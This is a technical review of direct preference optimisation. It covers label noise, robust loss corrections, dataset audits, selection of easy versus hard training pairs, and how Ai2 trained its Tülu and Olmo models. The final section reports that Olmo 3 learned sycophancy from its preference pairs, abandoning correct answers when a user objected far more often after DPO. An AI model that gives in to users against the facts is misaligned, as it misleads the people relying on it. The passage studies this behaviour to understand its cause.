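At β = 0.1, DPO made all the expert recordings used for measurement less likely, while APO-Zero made 99.8% of them more likely. The drop under DPO resembles likelihood displacement in text, but Vu and colleagues found other settings in which the recordings became more likely and the speech got worse. Training also requires converting the recordings into the model's own speech tokens, which removed most of their advantage in intelligibility.

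### Choosing a labeller for each pair

Developers can also send easy cases to a model and hard ones to people. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes such a system for labelling e-commerce data. The system accepts the model's direct answer when that is probably sufficient, has the model reason for longer when that is likely to help, and sends the case to a person when both seem unreliable.

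*Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) applies a similar idea to groups of language-model judges. It warns that even a judge with a different prompt or model may add no information once the others have answered. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) studies repeated queries to one judge whose scores vary each time. It finds that spreading the queries evenly across pairs wastes them on easy ones.

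These methods aim for more accurate labels at a given cost. More accurate labels may not train a better policy, since the small models' labels worked about as well as human labels even though the two disagreed on a third of the pairs.

### What random flips do to the optimum

Suppose a share p of people prefer response A to response B, and mistakes reverse each label independently with probability ε. The share of labels that favour A is then

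$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2\varepsilon)\big(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

With many judgements of this one pair, the DPO margin settles at the log-odds of this share, log(p̃/(1 − p̃)). Here is the effect of 10% flips:

| True preference for A | Optimal margin, no flips | Optimal margin, 10% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1.05 |
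| 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 |
| 100% | Infinite | 2.20 |

The last figure is ln 9, the margin at which the pushes from the correct and the wrong labels cancel. Label flips shrink mild preferences by about a fifth, but they make strong preferences hard to distinguish from unanimous ones.

Flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies each average win rate's distance from one half by 1 − 2ε, so IPO's optimum is the one that clean labels would give at β/(1 − 2ε). With 10% flips, training at β = 0.1 gives the clean-label optimum for β = 0.125, and lowering β to 0.08 would exactly recover the clean-label optimum for β = 0.1.

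If the flip probability ε is below one half, random label flips don't change the order of the average win rates. If responses are also drawn independently and judgements are unlimited, the flips don't change how DPO or IPO ranks the responses. With only one label per pair, a flip reverses the target for that pair. DPO also gives such a pair the most weight in its gradient once the model has learned the right preference from similar pairs. The model then disagrees with the label, as it would on a hard pair.

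### Correcting the loss for flips

An early remedy for noisy labels, conservative DPO (cDPO), treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε. Its loss is a weighted average of the DPO loss for the labelled order, with weight 1 − ε, and the DPO loss for the reversed order, with weight ε. This limits the margin, but flipped labels already shrink the margin, and cDPO shrinks it further instead of correcting for them. With unanimous preferences, 10% of labels flipped and ε = 0.1, the margin is 1.5 under cDPO, compared with 2.2 under ordinary DPO.

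Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reversed loss instead of adding it. Their robust DPO (rDPO) uses

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_l, y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

This works because, on average, training on noisy labels minimises the same loss as training on clean ones. If a pair's true order is A over B, the label is right with probability 1 − ε and wrong with probability ε. Averaged over these two cases, the loss for the true order has a total coefficient of ((1 − ε)² − ε²)/(1 − 2ε), which is 1, and the coefficients of the reversed loss cancel.

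This correction needs more data. By the paper's bound, rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO does with clean labels, which is 1.6 times as many at 10% flips and 25 times at 40%. The correction also adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the gradient weight, so at ε = 0.1 the weight never falls below 0.125. As a result, the loss on a pair with a single label keeps falling without limit as the margin grows. The guarantee avoids this by assuming bounded model parameters, but in practice training has to stop before the margin grows too large.

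Chowdhury and colleagues first tested rDPO on film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped, using a sentiment classifier's score as the true reward. They then tested it on Anthropic HH without adding noise.

| Objective | Film reviews, mean reward (maximum 1) | HH, gain in win rate, GPT-2-large | HH, gain in win rate, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 22.2% | 45.8% |
| cDPO | 0.83 | 18.3% | 39.2% |
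| IPO | 0.82 | – | – |
| SLiC | 0.90 | – | – |
| rDPO | 0.99 | 24.3% | 51.2% |

The gains are measured against the fine-tuned model. On film reviews, rDPO matched DPO trained on clean labels, though the noise in this test was the kind that the correction assumes. The evidence from HH is weaker because ε = 0.1 was chosen from four values by rDPO's accuracy on test pairs, and the larger gradient weight may have helped in the same way as a smaller β. In experiments by Afzali and colleagues, rDPO did slightly worse than DPO on the original labels.

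Users of rDPO also have to guess the flip rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that 5% to 20% covers most real annotation noise but offers no evidence for this range.

### Planning for the worst case

Distributionally robust methods prepare for the worst labels within some distance of the observed ones, so they don't need a flip rate. The version by Kim, Verma and colleagues, DPO-PRO, starts from an estimate q of how often people prefer the first response. It replaces q with the least favourable value for the current policy within

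$$q \pm \sqrt{\rho\, q(1-q)}$$

where ρ sets the amount of caution. Suppose ρ = 0.03. If 80% of judges prefer A and the policy agrees, the loss uses 73%, which lowers the optimal margin from 1.39 to 1.0. Preferences weaker than about 58.5% count as ties, because the worst case always opposes whichever response the policy favours. With a single yes-or-no label, q is 0 or 1, the adjustment is zero, and DPO-PRO is the same as DPO.

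The small language model Phi-3-mini was trained on UltraFeedback, and its responses were compared with the chosen responses in that dataset. Dr. DPO is an earlier robust method that also guards against changes in the prompts and responses. Each table cell gives two win rates, the first judged by a reward model and the second by GPT-4o-mini.

| Flips | DPO | Dr. DPO | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
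| None | 29.8% / 43.8% | 29.4% / 44.9% | 31.3% / 41.7% |
| 30% | 28.2% / 36.2% | 29.1% / 38.8% | 27.7% / 33.3% |
| 60% | 21.8% / 27.0% | 21.4% / 25.5% | 23.2% / 29.0% |

The paper reports that DPO-PRO does best at every noise level on the reward-model measures, but this does not hold in its own results at 30% flips, where DPO and Dr. DPO beat DPO-PRO at every setting of ρ. DPO-PRO does best under both judges only at 60% flips. Most labels are wrong at that level, so a method that learns less from them does less damage.

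### Errors and disagreements that aren't random

Real labelling errors often follow a pattern. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) trained Pythia-2.8B on HH after flipping labels according to response length, which created a bias towards shorter answers. With at least 20% of labels flipped, Dr. DPO had lower preference accuracy than plain DPO. A loss can't remove a consistent error without further information, because the error looks the same as a preference in the data.

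Other methods estimate which individual labels are wrong. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates how likely each pair is to be correctly labelled, flipped or tied, and beat the other robust losses with Qwen2.5-1.5B at random flip rates from 5% to 30%. In simulations, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found that flips are easier to detect when the true preference is clearer, and that no method can undo flips on nearly tied pairs.

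Disagreement between people is a different problem from labelling mistakes, but it can produce the same data. If 90% of labels favour A, everyone may prefer A and 10% of the labels may be mistakes, or 10% of people may prefer B. rDPO with ε = 0.1 assumes the first explanation and pushes the margin towards infinity. If the second is true, it treats the minority's preference as an error.

An average can also hide two groups with opposite preferences. If half the labellers always want short answers and half always want long ones, the labels split evenly, as they would if nobody cared about length. DPO then trains the policy towards a margin of zero, which suits neither group, like the lukewarm coffee in the example by Dumoulin and colleagues. Recording who gave each label would help where collecting more of the same labels wouldn't, because people with a real preference repeat it across prompts,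 while random mistakes show no such pattern.

### An audit of five public datasets

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) checked the labels in five public datasets with the reward model FsfairX. The datasets were UltraFeedback, the Tülu 3 pairs (TuluDPO), a mixture made for ORPO, the human-rated HelpSteer, and Code-Preference-Pairs, where the rejected response is a program with bugs inserted. In every dataset except the code one, FsfairX scored the rejected response higher in 20% to 30% of pairs.

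These labels aren't necessarily wrong. Even if people followed the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model's scores were exactly right, 27% of labels would disagree with the reward model on pairs with a score gap of 1. Reward models also make mistakes, and FsfairX isn't independent of the data because it was trained partly on UltraFeedback. Some of the disagreement may also come from how the audit built its pairs. For HelpSteer, it averaged ratings of five qualities, including verbosity and complexity, so the chosen response wasn't always the one rated most helpful.

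A second reward model gave a similar spread of score differences on two of the datasets, but this doesn't show that the two models' scores contradict the same labels.

Djuhera and colleagues then built a new mixture, UltraMix. They kept pairs with clear prompts, labels consistent with FsfairX's scores, and high-scoring chosen responses. When this first version did poorly on some tasks, they added back pairs for mathematics, code and instruction following. The scores are averages over 14 benchmarks.

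| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| TuluDPO | 273,000 | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| UltraMix, first version | 170,000 | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| UltraMix, with more mathematics and code | 187,000 | 55.36 | 61.62 |
| UltraMix, final version | 190,000 | 56.04 | 62.05 |

The final mixture beat TuluDPO on all eight models tested, by 1.1 to 2.5 points, with 30% fewer pairs. Cleaner labels can explain only part of the improvement. For Llama, the first round of filtering added 0.2 points, and the 20,000 extra pairs added another 1.9.

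A test on a newer dataset, HelpSteer3, isolates the effect of the labels better. Removing the pairs whose labels conflicted with FsfairX's scores raised the average score by 0.72 points for Llama and 0.37 for Qwen. Keeping only the pairs with the largest score gaps lowered it by 1.08 and 0.67. The small gain from removing conflicting pairs could come from having fewer wrong labels, but also from having fewer pairs of similar quality, since a reward model's scores are most likely to conflict with a label when the two responses are about equally good.

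## Experiments on easy and hard pairs

A pair can be hard to learn because its responses are about equally good, because its label is wrong, or because the model lacks the skill to tell the responses apart. Experiments on whether to train on hard pairs have produced conflicting results. In some, models trained on only the hardest tenth of a dataset did better than models trained on all of it, while in others, dropping the hardest half also improved results. One reason for the conflict is that the experiments measure difficulty in different ways.

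### What counts as hard

| Measure | A pair is hard if |
|---|---|
| External reward gap | A reward model scores the two responses almost equally, or the rejected one higher |
| Implicit reward margin | A model trained with DPO has a small or negative margin on it |
| Learning time | Its margin becomes reliably positive only late in training |
| Likelihood gap | The starting model finds the two responses about equally likely |
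| Similarity | The two responses closely resemble each other |
| Ability | The prompt requires something the model can't do |

These measures often give conflicting results. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found only a weak correlation between external gaps and implicit margins on UltraFeedback. Some pairs had large positive implicit margins but strongly negative external gaps.

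Learning time and implicit margin are more closely related. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran DPO 40 times with four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. For each of 300 held-out pairs, they recorded the step after which the margin stayed above 0.4. The models learned the pairs in much the same order in every run.

Recording learning times takes a lot of compute, so for whole datasets they used validation loss instead. They trained models on half of the pairs and computed the DPO loss on the other half. This loss had a correlation of at least 0.92 with learning time. For a single model, ranking pairs from high to low loss is the same as ranking them from low to high margin m.

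### How the losses treat hard pairs

DPO already gives more weight to hard pairs, because its gradient is scaled by σ(−m). IPO's weight is proportional to 0.5 − m, which emphasises hard pairs more strongly and becomes negative when m exceeds the target of 0.5.

| Reward margin | DPO weight, before the factor β | DPO push, relative to margin 0 | IPO push, relative to margin 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 1.8 | 5 |
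| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.2 | −3 |

A mislabelled pair that the model confidently orders against its label therefore has more influence in IPO than in DPO, so the choice of pairs may matter more for IPO. Deng and colleagues report that IPO's win rates rose by over 12% when they used 6,000 selected pairs instead of all of UltraFeedback. They didn't test whether the shape of the loss caused the gain.

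### Keeping the hardest tenth

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, keep the 10% of pairs with the lowest implicit margins. They computed the margins with a released Llama 3 model that had already been through DPO, and then trained a different model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, on the selected pairs. GPT-4o judged the results on AlpacaEval. These are the length-controlled win rates, which started from 2.6% before DPO:

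| Dataset | Pairs | Random 10% | Hardest 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 385,000 | 16.6% | 17.9% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 77,000 | 19.6% | 20.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 61,000 | 17.5% | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 100,000 | 18.6% | 19.9% | 18.7% |

The hardest tenth beat the random tenth on every dataset, by 0.8 to 2.0 points across the length-controlled and raw win rates. Each figure has a margin of error of almost 3 points, so the evidence comes from the consistency of the result rather than from any one comparison. Selection also saved time on Skywork, where computing the margins and training on the selected pairs took 83 minutes, compared with 126 minutes for training on all the pairs.

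The same selection worked less well for training separate reward models. The hardest tenth of the pairs again beat a random tenth on all four datasets, but using all the pairs did better on three of them. On Skywork, accuracy on the reasoning part of the test was 61% with the hardest tenth and 84% with all the pairs.

Qi and colleagues attribute their results to the DPO gradient being larger for pairs with small margins. But those margins come from the model that selects the pairs, while the model being trained starts with the same weight on every pair. The selection rule also keeps pairs with negative margins, even though Qi and colleagues call these undesirable because the preference labels may be reversed.

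### Dropping the hardest half

Gao and colleagues did the opposite and kept the 50% of UltraFeedback pairs with the lowest validation loss. They call this Selective DPO.

| Model | Measure | DPO, all pairs | DPO, easiest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 15.1% | 27.1% |
| Mistral 7B | AlpacaEval, raw | 12.5% | 28.9% |
| Mistral 7B | Arena-Hard | 10.4% | 17.0% |
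| Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 18.2% | 24.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval, raw | 15.5% | 25.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | Arena-Hard | 15.9% | 24.1% |

The raw win rates rose more than the length-controlled ones, partly because the models trained on easy pairs write longer responses. Dropping hard pairs can also harm other abilities. Mistral's score on the GSM8K mathematics problems was 40.7% before DPO, 30.4% after DPO on all pairs and 14.5% after DPO on the easiest half. Some of its answers were correct but in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%.

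Deng and colleagues compared hard and easy pairs more directly. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on 2,000 pairs with the highest margins, the lowest margins, or margins near zero. They computed implicit margins with a small model trained on 2,000 random pairs from the same dataset, and external margins with a Skywork reward model. GPT-4 judged the trained models' responses.

| Pairs | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
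|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Highest implicit margins | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit margins near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Lowest implicit margins | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| Largest external gaps | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| External gaps near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Most negative external gaps | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| High on both | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
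| Full dataset | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Training on pairs with strongly negative margins gave poor results on every dataset, whichever margin was used. Pairs with margins near zero also gave worse results than random pairs. The easiest pairs usually gave the best results, but neither margin was reliable alone. Pairs with the highest implicit margins did worse than random pairs on TL;DR, and those with the highest external margins did slightly worse than random pairs on HH.

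The "high on both" pairs come from a method called BeeS. It converts each margin into a probability that the label is right, then combines the two:

$$p = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

If both probabilities are 0.9, the combined value is 0.99, but if one is 0.9 and the other 0.2, it is 0.69. A pair therefore ranks near the top only if both sources support its label.

### Why the results conflict

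The different definitions explain some of the conflict, but not the sharpest disagreement. Qi and colleagues select the pairs with the lowest implicit margins, and the same rule produced the worst implicit-margin result in Deng and colleagues' table. On UltraFeedback, training on these pairs worked slightly better than training on random ones in Qi and colleagues' study, and far worse in Deng and colleagues' study.

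The difference may come from the models that computed the margins. The two studies that found harm used models trained on part of the same dataset, so a negative margin marks a pair that contradicts the rest of the data. If the model was trained elsewhere, a negative margin may just mean that the dataset reflects different preferences from those the model learned. Deng and colleagues also selected more extreme pairs, about 3% of UltraFeedback instead of 10%. A direct test would use both kinds of model to select pairs for the same training run.

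Label errors are another likely cause. Gao and colleagues disagree, because reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in a smaller dataset didn't prevent the drop in quality. But this only rules out that most of those labels were wrong, since if a third were wrong, reversing them all would leave two thirds wrong. Better evidence for their view is that correcting labels with a reward model raised DPO's length-controlled win rate by less than a point.

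The paper's examples suggest that labeling errors are common among the hardest pairs. In one, the prompt asks whether a sentence follows from a text. The rejected response is "Yes." and the chosen one is a gushing, childlike speech about the World Cup. In the easiest pairs, the rejected response is the childlike one, so training on the hardest pairs partly teaches the model the opposite of what it learns from the easiest.

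Deng and colleagues found that training loss fell as quickly on pairs with strongly negative margins as on pairs with strongly positive ones, and more slowly on pairs with margins near zero. The strongly negative pairs therefore weren't hard to learn in the ordinary sense, so a lack of model capacity can't explain why they did so much harm.

Limited model capacity better explains why moderately hard pairs hurt performance. Gao and colleagues looked at three examples near the point where Mistral's performance began to decline. All had correct labels, but they required skills such as adding large numbers or translating Japanese into Filipino. They also trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5 on pairs sorted from easy to hard. The 3-billion-parameter model performed best after 64% of the pairs, the 7-billion model after 71% and the 14-billion model after 81%. This fits the idea that larger models can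 use harder pairs, but the hardest pairs also came last, so the amount of training may have contributed to the decline.

Results with BeeS support the same conclusion. Training on the tenth of UltraFeedback that BeeS selected, instead of the full set, raised the length-controlled win rate from 39.7% to 46.2% for Qwen 2.5 7B, but only from 50.0% to 50.2% for the 14B model.

Even a random subset of the pairs often beats the full dataset. Qi and colleagues found that a random tenth of the pairs did so in four of eight comparisons, and Deng and colleagues also found that random pairs beat the full set on TL;DR and UltraFeedback. This suggests that training on the full set ran too long or used poor settings. A random subset of the same size as the selected one is therefore a fairer baseline than the full set.

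Gao and colleagues took the DPO baseline scores in their table from the SimPO paper. Gorbatovski and colleagues reached 24.5% with carefully tuned IPO on the same base model and datasets, using all the pairs, so much of the apparent 12-point gain for Mistral may come from a weak baseline. In Gao and colleagues' own runs, with a tuned learning rate for DPO, hard pairs lowered the win rate, as judged by a reward model, by an average of 9.4% across four models, so the harm from hard pairs doesn't depend on the borrowed scores.

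### Clear preferences that the model hasn't learned

The most useful pair might be one with a clear preference that the model doesn't yet share. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, measure this as

$$M = |\text{external reward gap}| - |\text{implicit reward margin}|$$

DPO's implicit margin can't distinguish pairs before training, so they use SimPO's margin, which needs no reference policy. A small margin here means that the starting model assigns the two responses similar likelihoods, not that a trained model failed to learn the pair. Their success with small margins therefore doesn't contradict the results of Deng and colleagues.

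They kept the top 40% of pairs, about 24,000, and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-IT on them with SimPO. Compared with training on a random 40%, this raised the length-controlled win rate by 2.5 points for Llama and 6.2 for Gemma, and the Arena-Hard win rate by 4.7 and 7.1. Choosing pairs by either part of the formula alone also helped, but less.

Using absolute values helps keep wrongly labelled pairs out of the selection. In one pair, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the right one, while the language model's margin was 5.5 in the other direction. Subtracting the signed margins gives 11.7, which would make this pair a top choice for training. Subtracting their absolute values gives 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3. GPT-4's judgments also matched the labels more often when the selection used absolute values.

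Huang and colleagues also prove that hard pairs speed up training in an ideal case, where every response has its own parameter and the preferences are known exactly. Always choosing the pair with the largest error then takes less than half as many steps as random sampling. When some labels are wrong, the pairs with the largest apparent errors are often the mislabeled ones, so the same strategy would tend to select bad data.

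Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, derive a related rule from gradients. They want text that suits a particular user, as measured by an external score q, and ask how much a DPO step on a pair would raise the average score. If the gradients of the two responses are unrelated and about equally long, the improvement is roughly proportional to

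$$\sigma(-m)\,\big(w_w\, q_w - w_l\, q_l\big)$$

where w_w and w_l are the ratios of the policy's probability to the reference policy's for the chosen and rejected responses. At the start of training both ratios are 1 and every margin is 0, so the best pairs are those with the largest gap in score. Later, the rule also takes into account what the model has learned.

With the ratios included, the rule depends on where the score's zero lies. If the scores are 0.8 and 0.3 and the ratios are 0.2 and 1, the bracket is −0.14, which suggests that training on the pair would do harm. Subtracting 0.5 from both scores doesn't change the user's preferences, but it changes the bracket to +0.26.

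Leaving out the ratios avoids this. The value of a pair is then its score gap times its DPO weight. For a score gap of 0.5, the value is 0.44 at a margin of −2, 0.25 at 0 and 0.06 at 2. Unlike the measure by Huang and colleagues, this one favours pairs whose responses the model and the external score rank differently, so it depends more on the score being right.

Jin and colleagues report that their method improves style and preference alignment over standard versions of DPO. The assumption that gradients are unrelated is doubtful when two responses share much of their text, since overlapping gradients are one reason chosen responses can become less likely.

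### Which pairs help a particular model

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that the value of a pair depends on the model. They estimate it with an *influence function*, which approximates how removing one pair from the training data would affect the loss on a validation set. After some simplification, the influence of a pair d is

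$$I(d) = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{val}}^{\top}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(d)$$

where ℓ(d) is the loss on the pair and L_val is the average loss on the validation pairs. If the influence is positive, a small step that lowers the loss on the pair also lowers the validation loss.

Zhang and colleagues split 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into three equal groups by influence and continued training two small models on each. Only the middle group steadily improved both the loss on separate test pairs and the average margin. With the low-influence group, the test loss rose and the average margin became negative. With the high-influence group, the test loss fell at first and then rose, while the average margin kept growing. The models were widening the margins of a few test pairs while reducing those of many others. Zhang and colleagues suggest that validation pairs also contain subjective and mistaken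 judgements, so a pair that matches them extremely well may not teach a general preference.

Computing influence for 5,000 pairs took about 10 hours with a 1-billion-parameter model. Their practical rule takes 5 minutes and uses two substitutes. One is the implicit reward margin after a short period of training. The other is the loss difference, which is the current model's loss on a pair minus the loss of a second model trained on the validation set. The rule keeps a pair only if both values fall within a middle range:

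$$\xi_{\text{low}} < \text{loss difference} < \xi_{\text{high}} \quad \text{and} \quad \tau_{\text{low}} < m < \tau_{\text{high}}$$

The four thresholds are percentiles tuned for each model, and filtering with them kept 52% to 64% of the pairs. The table shows each model's length-controlled win rate after DPO on UltraFeedback, measured against its own fine-tuned version on AlpacaEval prompts.

| Pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
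|---|---|---|
| All | 78.4% | 63.9% |
| Random 64% | 75.9% | 64.1% |
| Selected by GPT-4 scores, 64% | 81.1% | 63.8% |
| Selected by a reward model, 64% | 83.8% | 69.4% |
| Selected by the middle-range rule, 64% | 87.1% | 71.5% |
| Dropped by the middle-range rule | 61.2% | 58.3% |

Selecting pairs by GPT-4's scores helped Llama but not Qwen, which fits the view that a pair's value depends on the model. The pairs chosen by the middle-range rule also overlapped more between models from the same family than between models from different families.

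Other results suggest that the difficulty ranking is largely similar across models. Gao and colleagues found that different model families learn pairs in a similar order, and a 7B model did only slightly worse with a difficulty ranking from a 3B model than with its own. Qi and colleagues selected pairs with three model families, and the resulting reward models scored within about 1 point of each other. Models may rank pairs similarly but differ in how many of the hardest ones they can learn from.

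### Easy pairs from poor prompts

Vague or incomplete prompts can produce very easy pairs. In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) had Llama 3 8B write several responses to each of 1,500 UltraFeedback prompts. Better prompts raised the reward of both the best and the worst responses. With a poor prompt, the rejected response is more likely to be an obvious failure. The model soon learns to avoid it, and the pair then contributes little to the DPO gradient.

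They repair such prompts instead of discarding them. The model being trained writes two responses, and if either scores below a threshold, GPT-4o rates the prompt on qualities such as clarity and completeness and then rewrites it. The model writes two new responses, and the process repeats up to three times. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval for Llama 3 8B trained with DPO, starting from 32,000 prompts:

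| Training data | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original prompts | 11.9% |
| Low-reward examples removed | 9.0% |
| Prompts paraphrased | 9.8% |
| Responses revised, prompts unchanged | 11.8% |
| Prompts repaired | 18.8% |

The gain was smaller for Mistral 7B, from 13.0% to 14.6%. Human evaluators found that 88.4% of the repaired prompts kept the original task, so most of the improvement probably doesn't come from changing the tasks.

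It may not come from having fewer easy pairs either. Repairing a prompt also improves the chosen response, whose quality mattered more than that of the rejected one in Pan and colleagues' experiments. The procedure draws new responses until both score well, which could raise their quality even without a better prompt. A cleaner test would keep the chosen responses and replace only the worst rejected ones.

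### Training from easy to hard

A *curriculum* keeps all the selected pairs but presents the easy ones first. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, sorting the easy pairs by difficulty worked about as well as shuffling them. Nearly all the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs. When the sorted data included hard pairs, mixing random pairs into every batch didn't prevent the decline at the end, so the sudden change in difficulty wasn't the main problem.

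CurriDPO, a curriculum method from 2024, sorts pairs by the gap in GPT-4 or reward-model scores. The original paper reported gains, but Gao and colleagues point out that it also used several pairs per prompt and updated the reference policy during training. Zhang and colleagues tested CurriDPO under the same conditions as ordinary DPO. On AlpacaEval prompts, its win rates were 74% to 75% for Llama 3.1 8B and about 62% for Qwen3 8B. DPO on all the pairs without a curriculum did slightly better, at 78.4% and 63.9%.

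## What released models use

As Djuhera and colleagues note, developers of most frontier models don't release their preference pairs, and often don't disclose the training objective either. Public knowledge of how released models are trained on preferences therefore depends on a few open projects, especially those of Ai2, a nonprofit AI institute.

A technical report is good evidence that a whole recipe works, but weaker evidence about any one part of it. A new release usually changes the base model, prompts, responses and settings together, and developers rarely report what they tried and dropped. The most useful parts of a report are the ablations, which change one thing at a time.

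### From Zephyr to Tülu 3

When DPO appeared, most open models that people called aligned had only had supervised fine-tuning, and many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF. Lambert credits Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, both released in late 2023, with starting the wave of open work on DPO. UltraFeedback also helped by giving small teams a large set of preference pairs without the cost of human labels.

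Meta's Llama 3 followed in July 2024 with six rounds of training. In each round, Meta used a reward model to pick the best of several sampled responses, trained Llama 3 on them, and then applied DPO. According to Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a conversation from summer 2026, Meta used no online reinforcement learning, so the reward model served only to filter responses.

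Ai2 trained Tülu 3 (November 2024) with fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. Geng and Lambert (2026) recount in *Research in the Wild* that 22 models wrote the responses for the DPO pairs and GPT-4o judged them. Djuhera and colleagues audited five public datasets, and the Tülu 3 pairs gave the best average score. Their Llama model scored 54.0 with these pairs and between 50.2 and 52.1 with the others, though the Tülu 3 set is also more than four times the size of UltraFeedback.

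Ai2 then applied the same recipe to OLMo 2 but had to retune the learning rate, because OLMo 2 needed significantly higher rates than the Llama model in Tülu 3. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that 2 × 10⁻⁶ worked best of the five DPO learning rates tested, which ranged from 8 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶.

### How delta learning reached Olmo 3

For Olmo 3, Ai2 first tried updating the old pipeline with a newer pool of models and GPT-4.1 as the judge. The new pairs were no better than the OLMo 2 ones. *Olmo 3* (2025) suggests that nearly all the models in the new pool were good, so the chosen and rejected responses barely differed.

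Geng and colleagues had argued that the difference between the two responses matters more than the quality of either. Ai2 applied this idea to its judged pairs by always including weak models among those that generated responses and always using the worst response as the rejected one. It also built pairs without a judge, taking the chosen responses from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B. The table shows the effect on a development version of the 7B Instruct model.

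| Preference pairs | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2 pairs | 55.5 |
| Updated judge and pool | 55.4 |
| Updated, with weak models added | 56.3 |
| Updated, with weak models and the worst response rejected | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, no judge | 57.6 |
| Both kinds | 60.4 |

All of these runs used preference pairs in the same training stage, so this is good evidence that the pairs matter. Based on the report's figures for variation between evaluation runs, chance would move such an average by only about 0.25 points, though this excludes variation between training runs. The benefit of combining both kinds is less certain than the 2.8-point gain over the Qwen pairs alone suggests. About two thirds of that gain comes from one reasoning benchmark, BBH, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9. The average gain on the other eight benchmarks was 1.0 point.

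The final Instruct dataset had about 260,000 pairs. The Think model, which writes out its reasoning before answering, used 200,000 pairs, all from the two Qwen models. Few open models produced such reasoning, so the pairs couldn't come from a large pool of models.

In an ablation on the 7B Think model, fine-tuning on Qwen3 32B's responses lowered the average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO with the same model's responses as the chosen ones raised it to 72.9. The report attributes the drop to these responses being weaker than the data the model had already learned from. Qwen3 32B itself averaged 83.2, so the responses came from a much stronger model than the one being trained. As in the delta learning experiments, though, DPO improved the model using responses that were harmful to imitate.

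Geng and Lambert describe several obstacles that the original paper hadn't prepared them for. Models introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. Some did better on hallucination tests but seemed to hallucinate more in use, which the team traced to length bias. The effect of the prompt mix was also hard to predict. For example, *Olmo 3* reports that adding more coding prompts lowered coding scores. In the end, the team put together nine candidate mixes by intuition and tested them.

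Another difficulty was that the stages depend on each other. One fine-tuned model could score lower than another and still end up much better after DPO. Researchers can hold the starting model fixed in a paper, but at Ai2 several teams were changing different stages at the same time. Larger runs also brought engineering failures, which the team fixed by changing how the GPUs communicated and how the model was split across them.

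Length caused a similar conflict between DPO and reinforcement learning. Chosen responses were often much longer than rejected ones, by more than 500 tokens in a fifth of pairs. For chat and multi-turn prompts, Ai2 kept only pairs that differed by at most 100 tokens. This lowered some mathematics scores after DPO but led to a better model after reinforcement learning, possibly because shorter answers fit more easily into the 8,000 tokens allowed at that stage. Ai2 also needed to limit the amount of data, because scores on AlpacaEval and a logic benchmark stopped improving at 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, although competition mathematics kept improving for longer.

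### What else the pairs taught

Olmo 3 also learned unintended behavior from its preference pairs. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions and then had the user object to a correct answer. Olmo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after.

The pairs contain no obvious examples of giving in to the user. Only 4% are multi-turn conversations, and the user corrects a fact in only 11 of them. The behavior more likely comes from the contrast between the two Qwen models, since the 32B model gives in 22.5 times as often as the 0.6B one. A model trained only on the Qwen pairs gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the chosen and rejected responses were swapped. The emoji example shows the same effect.

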